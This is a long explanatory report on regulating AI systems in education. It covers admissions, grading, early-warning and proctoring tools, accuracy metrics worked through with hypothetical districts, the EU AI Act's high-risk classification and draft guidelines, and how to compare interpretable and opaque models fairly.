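# Regulating AI in education: transparency, accountability, fairness, and the balance between accuracy and interpretability

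## Educational AI and the terms used to judge it

Educational AI is software that schools, universities, exam bodies and education authorities use to make or support decisions about students, such as whom to admit, where to place them, what grade to give their work, who needs help and who may have cheated. Some of these programs follow rules that people wrote by hand. Most newer ones are models, meaning a computer derived the rules from records of past students or past work. The term also covers the chatbots and tutoring programs that students and teachers use every day, where a single output usually has smaller consequences.

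Rules for such software have several aims. Students and parents should be able to find out that a system is in use and how it works. The system should not treat some groups worse than others without good reason, and someone should be accountable for its mistakes. It should also be accurate, which can conflict with making it understandable, because the model that is easiest to follow is not always the one that predicts best. The amount of accuracy a school loses by choosing the understandable model varies from case to case and has to be measured.

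Nearly every rule refers to a developer and a deployer. The developer is the company or body that builds and supplies a system, and the deployer is the school, university, exam body or authority that uses it. The European Union's AI Act, a law that sorts systems by the risk of their intended use, calls the developer the "provider".

### The systems, by the decision they affect

An admissions system takes an applicant's grades, test scores and sometimes essays or a recorded interview, and returns a score, ranking or recommendation. An admissions officer then acts on the result, unless the university lets a low score reject an applicant automatically. Within a school or district, placement systems use test results and earlier marks to suggest a course, track or school, and a counsellor, head teacher or district office usually makes the final decision. Burch, Byon and colleagues (2026) warn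 that placement tools can misjudge what bilingual students are able to do and push them towards lower tracks, because developers often train the tools on mostly English material. Their study of AI purchasing, *How Districts Can Align AI with Students’ Civil Rights*, included a survey of leaders in 27 large urban US districts.

Automated grading takes a student's answer or essay and returns a mark, sometimes with comments. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) describes one common method, which is to train a model on essays that people have already marked until it can reproduce the human scores. Such a model can also reproduce the markers' mistakes. Who acts on the mark depends on the kind of assessment. In summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, a teacher or exam body records the result and the student bears the consequences.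 In formative assessment, which is only meant to help the student learn, the student reads the comments and tries again.

An early-warning system scores students by their risk of failing, dropping out or not graduating. The inputs are typically attendance, marks, test scores and discipline records, sometimes with demographic data. A developer builds the system from the records of earlier students whose outcomes are known. The computer repeatedly adjusts the weight on each input until its predictions come close to those outcomes. The output is a risk score or a flag, and a counsellor, teacher or support team decides what to do about it. A flag can lead to tutoring, but Burch and colleagues point out that staff may also quietly steer a high-risk student away from demanding courses, and that the student has little chance to challenge the label.

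Exam-monitoring software (often sold as "remote proctoring") takes in webcam video, sound, and a record of the student's screen. It returns a list of suspicious moments or an overall suspicion score, which an invigilator or a misconduct panel then reviews. Similarly, detectors of AI-written text estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote an essay, and a teacher then has to decide whether to open a case.

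Tutoring systems work from a student's running record of answers. Many estimate the student's chance of solving each new problem, then offer problems at what Gillani and colleagues call the "learning edge", meaning those the student has not yet solved but is most likely to solve next. Others use a simple rule, such as counting a topic as mastered after three correct answers in a row. According to Vincent-Lancrin, writing for the OECD, some tools also take account of motivation, effort and how well students manage their own learning. The software largely acts on its own output by setting the next task, and the student and teacher see the result. The stakes look low, but some proponents argue that a school could do without separate exams if a tutoring program already measures what a student knows. A school that did this would turn a formative tool into a summative one without changing the software.

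Many current products in all five groups run on a language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can write, summarise, mark or converse. The company selling the product to the school often licenses the model from another company and adds instructions, a screen design and perhaps some school data. In *Time for a Pause*, a policy brief that urges schools to stop adopting AI until public oversight exists, Williamson, Molnar and Boninger (2024) expected the vast majority of AI applications to end up running on proprietary models from a few corporations. They also cite an analysis of ten leading models whose developers had published little about the data and computing used to build them.

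Regulators may find that a supplier cannot answer questions about training data because it never saw the data. The supplier may also be unable to promise that the system will behave the same way next term if the model's developer can replace the model. A supplier that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can at least keep using the same version.

### Five terms that rules tend to run together

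The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability*, a page of guidance on AI in education, treats a lack of "transparency, explainability and interpretability" as a single "black box problem". This is a fair description of what worries parents, but the wording causes difficulties because a developer can satisfy one of the three and fail the others, and each needs different evidence.

Transparency concerns what people outside the system can find out about it, including whether it is in use, what data went into it, how well it performs, and who oversees it. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), a statement of principles from the US testing organisation ETS, gives the example of a plagiarism detector. Its developer should disclose the methods, the training and evaluation data, the performance figures, and any assumptions about which patterns of behaviour indicate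 cheating.

A model is interpretable if a person can directly follow how it gets from inputs to output, as with a points scorecard or a short decision tree. Opaque models are too complex to follow this way. They include large ensembles (which combine the outputs of many models), neural networks and language models, and publishing every number inside one would not make it interpretable.

Explainability means that someone can give the user an understandable reason for a particular output. In an interpretable model, the calculation itself is the reason, while an opaque model needs a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, which may misdescribe what the model did. Johnson distinguishes between whether an explanation exists and whether it is meaningful or accurate. In Johnson's example, a system rates a candidate's communication skills from a video interview, and the candidate learns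 that it analysed facial expressions, speech patterns and eye contact. That would satisfy a rule that merely requires "an explanation", but the candidate may still have no idea why the score was low.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the system's results, correct errors and remedy any harm. Johnson places this duty on developers, while Burch and colleagues want one named district official to be responsible for every high-stakes use, and a rule could require both.

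Fairness concerns how the system treats different groups of students. In Johnson's account of testing, a scoring system should not favour one group over another beyond what real differences in the measured skill would explain. Checking this requires the system's output, the outcome or human judgement that the output should match, and each student's group. There are several ways to compare them, and a system can pass one and fail another.

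A system can be interpretable without being transparent. For example, a scorecard might predict which students will not graduate on time by giving two points for missing more than a tenth of school days, two for failing a core course and one for a suspension, then flagging anyone with three points or more. The model is interpretable because anyone who sees the card can work out a score by hand. But the system is not transparent if the developer treats the points as a trade secret and the district never tells families that the card exists.

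Publishing the card would fix that but not other faults. If schools suspend some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour, the card reproduces that difference, which is a matter of fairness. If an attendance record is wrong and nobody at the district is responsible for correcting it, accountability is also missing.

### Measuring the errors

Such a scorecard can be judged by counting its correct and incorrect predictions. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 1,000 will not graduate on time. The scorecard flags 1,000 students, 450 of them correctly.

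| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 550 | 8,450 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged students who really are at risk. Here it is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, so more than half the students on a counsellor's list do not need to be there. Recall is the share of at-risk students whom the system flags. It is also 45%, because the system catches 450 of the 1,000 students who will not graduate on time. The two figures match only because the district flags exactly as many students as are at risk. The false-positive rate is the share of students who would graduate on time but are flagged anyway, which is 550 out of 9,000, or 6.1%.

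A developer can truthfully advertise that the scorecard's 550 mistaken flags affect only about 6% of students who are on track, and a critic can truthfully reply that they make up most of its flags. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The scorecard is correct about 8,900 of 10,000 students, or 89%, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 90% and help no one. A district that picked 1,000 students at random would expect to find about 100 true cases, so the scorecard finds 4.5 times as many as random selection would. That may well be worth having if a flag leads to an offer of tutoring, but it is much harder to defend if a flag leads to a student losing a place.

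The figures also change with the threshold. If the district lowered it to flag 2,000 students, the same model might catch 650 of the true cases. Recall would rise to 65%, precision would fall to 32.5%, and the false-positive rate would rise to 15%. The district's choice of threshold depends on how many mistaken flags it will accept for each extra student it catches.

Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If the scorecard were used in another district of 10,000 where only 300 students will miss graduation, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch 135 of the 300 and wrongly flag about 593 others. Precision would drop to roughly 19%. This matters because small districts often lack enough past records to train their own model. Gillani and colleagues describe developers starting from models trained in larger school systems. Precision measured in the original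 district is a poor guide to precision in the new one.

Two further measures describe the risk scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. One is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen student who will not graduate on time than to a randomly chosen student who will. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, a good figure does not guarantee acceptable errors at the threshold the district uses.

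Calibration is how closely the risks a model reports match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 students a 30% risk, about 60 of them should turn out not to graduate on time. A model can rank students well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk reported by a well-calibrated model would leave the order, and so the AUC, unchanged, but the percentages would be wrong. A model can also be perfectly calibrated overall and useless, as it would be if it gave every student in the first district a risk of 10%, because it could not tell any student from another. A counsellor who only needs a list of whom to see first can live with poor calibration, but one who tells a parent "your child has a 30% chance of not graduating on time" needs the percentage to be accurate.

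### How widely schools use AI, and how many have a policy

Recent surveys find that AI use in US schools is common, but they differ on how common. The highest figure for teachers comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which found that 85% used AI in the 2024–25 school year and only about half had any training or information about it from their school (reported in GovTech, *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up*, 2026). RAND, a research organisation, found that 53% of core-subject teachers and 54% of students were using AI by 2025 (reported in eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace*, 2026). Gallup found that 59% of US school educators had used it over the past year (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026). Different questions and samples probably account for much of the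 variation.

RAND found that AI use grew by more than 15 percentage points within one to two years. Growth may have levelled off among educators, since *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports steady use over the past year.

Estimates of AI use among US middle and high school students range from about 50% to 84%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI. Among university students, use rose between 2023 and 2025 in all 15 countries the report compares. The United States and the United Kingdom had the lowest rates in 2025, at 67%, and Indonesia had the highest, at 95%.

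Policies are scarcer and often vague. Stanford HAI reports that about half of US middle and high schools have one, and that just 6% of teachers call those policies clear. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 public school teachers what guidance on AI they had received from administrators. Only 18% had received any formal guidance, and 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback (Malek Ash and Senseman, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*). In England, 2% of schools have a formal AI strategy, though a school can have rules on AI without a strategy (Hale, 2026, *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies*).

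Most of these figures cover people who choose to use AI tools for their own work. They exclude admissions models, early-warning systems and exam monitoring, which institutions buy and students cannot opt out of. The policies also often deal with homework. In EdSurge's *Study* of US district and school policies, the largest group, 44.3%, let students use AI only with the teacher's permission. A district could have such a policy but no rule about its risk scores.

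There is less evidence on the more consequential systems. The survey by Burch and colleagues is some of the best available, although its 27 large urban districts are not representative of the country. Over 80% of those districts write four or more privacy and data-governance protections into their AI contracts, but only about half have any protocol for checking whether a system is biased.

### Who can impose requirements

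Legislatures have the widest reach, but many have so far made limited use of it. Ohio's lawmakers required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and told the state education department to write a model policy that districts could copy. Ohio was the first US state to do so, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). By January 2026, 30 states had issued guidance on AI in education, but Stanford HAI describes state guidance as largely nonbinding and says local authorities are left to vet tools.

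Education ministries and departments can go further where they control what schools buy or teach. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in primary schools in March 2025 but reversed the policy within months after parents and teachers objected. Williamson and colleagues propose that US states create an independent body to review and approve every digital educational product before schools use it. Exam regulators oversee less but have more control over it. In England, Ofqual sets conditions for the bodies that award regulated qualifications, and it can apply them to automated marking as it can to any other marking.

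Other bodies can act without an AI-specific law. Data-protection authorities in Europe can investigate how a school uses student data and order the school to stop using it. In the United States, a federal privacy law, FERPA, gives parents and adult students access to education records and the right to request corrections. Civil-rights bodies enforce the law against discrimination whether a person or a program made the decision. The European Convention on Human Rights backs up national rules in Europe, and the Council of Europe interprets Article 13 of the Convention as requiring states to give learners an effective remedy when the use of AI in education infringes their rights.

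As a buyer, a school district can also rule out a use of AI altogether, as New York City has done for high-stakes decisions such as grading and discipline, or write duties into the contract. Burch and colleagues recommend clauses that require the developer to supply the data access, documentation and technical help needed for a bias check. Such clauses can take effect at the next renewal, without new legislation. However, they depend on the district's bargaining power, and the same study finds that the large private-equity firms behind several major suppliers have reason to favour recurring, bundled contracts that districts struggle to leave. Students are not normally parties to the contract, so enforcement generally falls to the district when a developer breaks the terms.

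## Deciding which systems the rules cover

Whether the EU AI Act's main duties apply to an educational product depends on a sequence of tests. The product must be an AI system, and it must not do anything the Act bans. If its developer intends it for one of the four uses the Act lists under education, it is high-risk unless an exemption applies. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. High-risk status brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight, so developers have a reason to argue that their products are not high-risk.

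The law's education entry has four short points in the current text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains them at much greater length. Of the 31 educational examples it classifies, 12 are high-risk, 9 fall outside the listed uses, and 10 fall within a listed use but qualify for an exemption.

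The Act required the Commission to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). There was no sign of an adopted version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. National authorities will probably start from them anyway, so it is worth finding mistakes in the examples now.

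### What counts as an AI system, and what the Act bans

The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. Whether a simple model counts as an AI system can therefore depend on how it was built. A graduation scorecard probably doesn't count if district staff choose the points by hand, but it probably does if a computer derives the same points from the records of past students.

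Classification depends on what the developer intends the system for. Authorities judge this from the instructions, sales material and technical documents together. According to the European Commission, a developer that presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses. Terms of service that forbid exam marking will not keep the product out of the high-risk category if the company's advertising shows teachers marking exams with it.

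How a school uses a system can change whether the rules cover it. If a developer has clearly limited a general chatbot to lesson planning and a school uses it to mark final exams, the school has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and may take on the developer's legal duties.

A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot show that a system is not high-risk. The common sales argument that a product "only supports" the teacher or the admissions officer therefore fails.

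The Act bans some products outright, so the question of risk does not arise for them. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It covers both selling and using a system for this purpose. The Commission interprets "education institutions" to include public and private bodies that teach students of any age, online or in classrooms.

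It can be hard to decide whether a system infers emotions. The Act defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data, which the draft guidelines read as including facial expressions, posture and the way a person types, but not what they type. A classroom camera that reports which pupils look anxious is therefore banned, but a tutoring program that guesses from the wording of a student's messages that the student is frustrated may not be. Exam-monitoring software infers an emotion if it reports that a student seemed nervous, but only describes behaviour if it reports that the student looked away from the screen eleven times. A system exempt from the ban because it has a medical or safety purpose can still be high-risk.

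### The four listed uses

Point 3 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems that a developer intends for:

- (a) determining access or admission to educational institutions, or assigning people to them;
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process";
- (c) assessing the level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
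- (d) monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests.

The European Commission reads point (a) broadly, to include assigning students to courses within an institution, allocating children to public schools by address and capacity, and deciding who qualifies for a scholarship. Point (c) includes placement tests that sort new students into beginner, intermediate or advanced classes, and classifiers that recommend a programme for children with special educational needs.

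Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends heavily on who uses its output. A tool that recommends a course level is high-risk if the school uses it to place students, but falls outside the high-risk list if students use it to decide what to apply for. A platform that suggests degree programmes to school leavers falls outside the list for the same reason. The distinction is sensible because a student can ignore a bad suggestion more easily than a bad placement, but it assumes that students know the suggestion may be bad.

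The draft limits point (d) to supervised tests that lead to a grade or evaluation, whether the software monitors them live or analyses a recording later. Cameras used to detect bullying in corridors and cafeterias are outside the education list, although they may be high-risk under the Act's separate entry on biometric identification.

### The exemptions, and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision (the scope of Colorado's law also depends on the phrase "materially influence"). A developer can claim the exemption by showing that the system does any one of four things.

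The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by school year. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as by pointing out ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam paper. It may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as long as nobody replaces the original decision without proper human review. It may also do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating and indexing an applicant's documents. Under the draft, authorities should read all four conditions narrowly. For instance, software that only files documents can qualify, but scoring them or labeling some "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task.

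The developer makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale and register the product in an EU database, where a school can check whether a supplier has claimed an exemption. An authority that disagrees can order the developer to comply, and can fine a developer that misclassified a product to avoid the rules. A developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the draft treats linked parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

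A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from EU data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting students by age is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement about them. The Commission accepts that educational systems will often profile people, and it says the rule should apply to those that do.

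Taken seriously, this leaves few exemptions in education beyond tools that handle paperwork, exam questions and arithmetic, because most other educational systems exist to evaluate students. Even the exemptions the draft grants can be open to question. It exempts a tool that studies how each teacher has graded over time and flags anomalies, on the grounds that this is pattern detection. Elsewhere, it denies an exemption to a similar recruitment tool because that tool evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A teacher's grading record is also personal data about performance at work. The Act's preamble lists the teacher-grading tool as an example of an exempt system, so the legislators evidently meant to allow it, but a developer would be wise to have the tool examine grades without building a profile of the individual teacher.

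### Five examples from the draft

The table gives the draft's verdict on five products that a school might plausibly buy.

| Product | Listed use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading tool for tests and exams that count towards a final result | (b) | High-risk | It proposes grades for summative assessment |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports feed into teachers' grades | (b) | High-risk | It supports learning but also affects final grades |
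| Calculator that averages a student's marks | (b) | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Plagiarism checker for homework | None | Not high-risk | Homework is not a supervised test |
| Tool that confirms or rejects a proctor's suspicion of cheating | (d) | Exempt | Improves a completed human activity |

The verdicts on the grading tool and the learning assistant are easy to defend. The assistant is the more useful example because its verdict stops a developer from avoiding the category by calling a product "formative" when teachers will rely on its reports at the end of term. It also shows how much the classification depends on the developer's own description of the product. If another company sold identical software strictly for feedback, and said so in all its documentation, its product would initially fall outside the category. A school that then used the reports for grading would have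 changed the product's purpose.

The grade calculator probably does not need its exemption. It multiplies marks by fixed weights and adds them up without inferring anything, so it does not seem to be an AI system. This matters because an exempt AI system requires a written assessment and an entry in the database, while ordinary software requires neither.

The plagiarism checker's exclusion follows fairly directly from the words "during tests" in point (d), so any objection to it is an objection to the Act. The same reasoning also excludes detectors of AI-written text when a teacher runs them on essays written at home, even if the essay counts towards a degree and a positive result can start a misconduct case. Software that monitors a one-hour exam in a hall would be high-risk, although in a course assessed wholly by essays the detector may pose a greater danger to a student's record.

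### Does the summative limit fit the Act's words?

The most consequential choice in the draft is to limit point (b) to systems that contribute to a final decision based on summative assessment. According to the draft, the words "evaluate learning outcomes" imply this limit. On this reading, adaptive programs that adjust the difficulty of the material, tutoring systems and learning-analytics platforms are generally not high-risk.

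However, point (b) also mentions outcomes that steer the learning process, and adaptive tutors steer it constantly. The draft's explanation of evaluation nearly makes this point. It lists "automatically steering or personalising subsequent instructional pathways" among the uses of an evaluation, with remedial modules as an example, but three paragraphs later the draft excludes systems that work this way.

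The draft could be defended by reading the extra words as referring only to summative results that also steer learning, as when an end-of-term test sends a student to a remedial course. But the Act contains no such restriction, and "including when" normally widens a category. Many of the cases this reading leaves would also fall under point (c), which already covers decisions about a student's level. A court could accept the Commission's interpretation, but a developer should not treat it as settled.

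Steering can affect students without producing a grade. For example, a simple tutoring rule counts a topic as mastered after three correct answers in a row. If a student answers each problem correctly with probability *p*, the average number of problems needed per topic is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³. Two students might understand the mathematics equally well, but one answers 90% of problems correctly while the other, who is still learning the language of the questions, answers 70% correctly. They need about 3.7 and 6.4 problems per topic respectively. After 150 problems each, the first has covered about 40 topics and the second about 23, though no one has graded either of them.

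There is still a good case for the narrow scope. The Act targets a limited set of uses, and the European Commission wants to spare most systems an unnecessary burden. If a tutoring system sets an exercise that is too easy, it can adjust the next one and the teacher can step in, whereas a student given the wrong exam grade may lose a university place. If the full set of duties applied to every pronunciation coach and reading aid, small developers might withdraw products that help students, including those with dyslexia. Authorities would also have to divide their attention between exam-marking systems and vocabulary games. Article 6(3) supports this approach because it ties high-risk status to material influence on decisions.

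These arguments are strongest for tools that a student can stop using without penalty. They are much weaker for a compulsory program that controls which parts of the curriculum a student can see over a whole year. A rule could separate the two by covering any system that restricts a student's access to course content for longer than, say, a few weeks, whether or not it produces a grade. Such a rule would not cover the pronunciation coach, and it would give some effect to the words about steering.

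### Can an early-warning system escape as "learning analytics"?

The draft describes excluded learning-analytics platforms as ones that "track student engagement and progress and provide insights to teachers". A developer could describe an early-warning system such as Wisconsin's in the same terms. None of the draft's 31 examples is an early-warning system, a serious omission given how many schools might want to buy one.

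A forecast that a student will drop out does not clearly fit any of the four uses. It does not measure learning against a standard, so it is doubtful that point (b) covers it, even without the summative limit. Points (a) and (c) apply only if the system helps decide who enters a course or what level of education a student receives, so they do not cover a score that leads to a phone call home or an offer of tutoring.

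The profiling rule removes exemptions from systems that are already on the high-risk list, but it does not add systems to the list. A dropout score based on a student's personal data is clearly profiling, but that alone does not make it high-risk.

Using a score for placement changes whether the rules cover the system. If a developer advertises its scores as a way to assign students to remedial tracks, the system falls under point (a) or (c), and the profiling rule then blocks any exemption. If the developer offers only "insights" and a school starts using them for placement, the school may become responsible for the change of purpose. Burch and colleagues also warn of students being quietly steered away from demanding courses, which is harder to detect because nobody records it.

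The European Commission could close the gap without a new law from Parliament. Article 7, in the text that Eduverse reproduces, lets it add a use to the list if the use falls in a listed area and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The factors include whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are vulnerable because of their age or position, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. The first two favor adding early-warning systems, which score children who usually cannot decline. The third depends largely on how the school responds, since tutoring is easy to stop but lowered expectations are harder to undo. Until the list changes, an education ministry or district can apply high-risk standards to early-warning systems through its own purchasing rules.

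### Does exempting the suspicion tool fit the profiling rule?

The tool for checking suspected cheating is the weakest of the draft's education examples. A human proctor notices a student looking away from the screen or typing strangely during an online test and asks an AI system to check the suspicion. The system, trained on known cheating cases, analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The proctor may then open an investigation. The European Commission exempts the tool on the ground that it improves a completed human activity.

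The tool does profiling as the draft defines it, because it automatically analyses personal data, here keystrokes and mouse movements, to judge whether a student's behaviour fits the category of cheating. Since the tool falls within point (d), profiling should make it high-risk regardless of its other features. The draft does not explain why this rule does not apply.

The exemption is doubtful even without that rule. It applies only if a person has already finished an activity and reached a result, which the AI then refines without changing its substance. A suspicion is the start of an inquiry, and a tool that can "deny" a suspicion can reverse it. Under the draft, an improvement also must not alter the legal position of the people affected, and a developer cannot obtain an exemption merely by adding a human to the process. Yet this tool differs from the real-time behaviour analysis that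 the draft classes as high-risk mainly in that a human reviews the behaviour before the AI does.

A hypothetical example shows how much influence the tool could have. Suppose proctors suspect 50 students, 10 of whom cheated. The tool confirms the suspicion for 9 of the 10 who cheated and for 8 of the 40 who did not.

| | Cheated | Did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool confirms the suspicion | 9 | 8 | 17 |
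| Tool rejects the suspicion | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

A proctor who follows the tool drops 33 cases and pursues 17. This spares 32 honest students an investigation, which is the best argument for using the tool. But for the remaining 17, the chance of guilt appears to have risen from 20% to 53%, and 8 of them did nothing wrong but now face a panel with a machine's report against them. A tool that determines which two-thirds of cases are dropped materially influences the outcome, so it should be subject to the ordinary duties.

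The tool examines only students whom a person already had reason to doubt, which makes it less intrusive than blanket monitoring and preferable in that respect. But the Act makes no exception for profiling that begins with a person's suspicion. If the final guidelines keep this example, developers of monitoring software will have an incentive to add a button for the proctor to press before the analysis runs.

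### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amends the AI Act, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The delay does not affect the ban on inferring emotions.

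Legislators postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A developer that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, so compliance is slower and more expensive without the standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one standard, on how developers manage quality, and were still preparing the others. National supervision was also late. The postponement thus has a practical justification, although part of the burden falls on students affected by faulty systems in the meantime.

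If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption comes from the amended Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which is 16 months too early.

If a developer intends a system for public authorities, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A student who enters a three-year upper-secondary programme in September 2027 could therefore finish it before an older system at a state school has to meet the rules. A private university, by contrast, could keep using an unchanged admissions model indefinitely. Some institutions, such as publicly funded universities and independent exam bodies, will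 need legal advice on whether they count as public authorities.

Suppliers and schools will also dispute what counts as a "significant" design change. An old scoring model may run unchanged for years, but products built on language models change often. If replacing the underlying model counts, most of these products will soon come under the rules. If it doesn't, a supplier could replace nearly everything that determines a student's grade and still claim to be selling the 2027 product. A school signing a contract before December 2027 can avoid this dispute by requiring compliance from a fixed date.

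### Other ways to draw the line

South Korea also uses a list, but a shorter one. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes an AI system as "high-impact" if it operates in a listed field and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The education entry covers student evaluation in early-childhood, primary and secondary education. It is not limited to summative assessment, so a tutoring program that evaluates pupils could qualify if its effects were serious enough. The entry omits universities and does not name admissions or exam monitoring. A university admissions model might still fall under a separate entry for judgements with a major effect on a person's rights and duties, which gives hiring and loan screening as examples.

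Florida requires a parent to opt in before a student can use AI. This rule spares officials from deciding which products are dangerous, and it respects families who disagree about the technology. It works best for chatbots and tutoring programs, because a child whose parent declines can do the exercise another way. Consent works poorly for systems that an institution applies to everyone. A university cannot easily rank some applicants with a model and others by hand, and an early-warning system loses much of its value if the families of the students most at risk never return the form. Parents who do sign may know little about how the product works, and their consent does not make it more accurate.

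New York City bans student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, when students are about 14. Because the ban depends on the students' age and who uses the system, a head teacher can apply it without reading a technical document, unlike Article 6(3). The ban also applies regardless of a system's purpose. It forbids a language-practice chatbot for 12-year-olds, which the EU draft leaves outside the high-risk category, but not a model that scores the same children's risk of dropping out, because that model is neither generative nor student-facing. The city's separate rule against using AI for high-stakes decisions partly fills this gap, but it is unclear whether a dropout score counts as such a decision or only as information for the person who makes one. The EU draft leaves the same question open.

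## Measuring how much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Developers often defend an opaque model by claiming that it predicts better than any model a person could follow. This is sometimes true, and a school can check by comparing the opaque model with an interpretable one on records of past students whose outcomes are known. The comparison needs some care, because most of the common mistakes favour the opaque model.

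### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same students and the same inputs for both models. Suppose a developer's model uses daily attendance while the district's scorecard uses only yearly totals. If the developer's model finds more at-risk students, the extra data may be the reason. The district can test this by adding a count of recent absences to the scorecard, which keeps it readable, and running the comparison again.

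The test students should come from a later year than any of the students in the training data. Many developers instead test on a random fifth of past students. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of how to test models on tables of records, argues that a test should match how people will use the model, and that a random split can overstate accuracy when the task is to predict the future. A random split puts students from the same year in both the training and test data, so a model can score better by learning things specific to that year, such as a lenient exam. A flexible model can learn more of these patterns than a scorecard with a few inputs, so a random split may also exaggerate the accuracy gap between them. If the district plans to use the model in schools that supplied no training data, the test should hold out whole schools for the same reason.

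A model can also benefit from information that nobody would have on the day of the prediction. Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, lists several ways this happens. A forecast supposedly made in the first year may use a grade average that runs into the third, or the number of terms completed, which is close to being the outcome itself because students who drop out stop completing terms. Paz's remedy is to fix an observation date and exclude everything recorded after it. Such errors are easier to catch in a scorecard, where a line that gives two points for "fewer than four terms completed" looks odd, than in an opaque model with hundreds of inputs.

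A fair comparison puts as much effort into the interpretable model as into the opaque one. That means trying several kinds of interpretable model, tuning their settings on the same budget, and using older data if the opaque model does. *Early Prediction of Student Performance Using Bayesian Updating with Informative Priors* (Schwerter, Krivošija and colleagues, 2026) shows that older data can make an interpretable model more accurate. The study followed two successive cohorts, of 307 and 323 students, in a compulsory first-year mathematics course at a German university. The researchers used six weekly measures of online work to predict the probability of a clearly below-average grade with logistic regression, which converts a simple weighted sum into a probability. In the second year, they started from the first year's weights and updated them with the new data. By week 3, this model misclassified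 22% fewer students and missed 38% fewer at-risk students than a model that started afresh.

Those percentages come from a test group of about 80 students, and the study excluded everyone who postponed or never sat the exam, some of whom were probably at high risk. The lecturer, materials and grading standards also stayed the same, which made the second cohort easier to predict than the students most districts would face. Even so, it would be unfair to compare an opaque model trained on years of data from other clients with a simple model that starts each autumn with no earlier data.

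Next, the district needs a range of uncertainty around the difference. In the hypothetical district of 10,000 students, the scorecard flags 1,000 students, 450 of them correctly. Suppose an opaque model also flags 1,000, with 480 correct. If the two lists share 380 of the true cases, the opaque model finds 100 that the scorecard misses, and the scorecard finds 70 that the opaque model misses. The uncertainty comes from these 170 students, because the models agree about the other true cases. A rough 95% range for the difference is 30 ± 1.96 × √170, or from 4 to 56 students, so the opaque model is probably better, but perhaps by very little. In a district a tenth of the size, the difference would be 3 students, with a range from 5 fewer to 11 more, and the district could not tell which model was better.

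Finally, the district should compare the models at the number of students it can help, because AUC covers the whole ranking, including the thousands of students whom no counsellor will call. If the district has tutors for 300 students and both models place 180 true cases in their top 300, the interpretable model is just as accurate at that capacity, even if the AUCs differ. A policy that doesn't rank individuals, such as offering help to everyone in the schools with the lowest graduation rates, is also worth including in the comparison, since researchers in Wisconsin found that targeting whole schools can work about as well.

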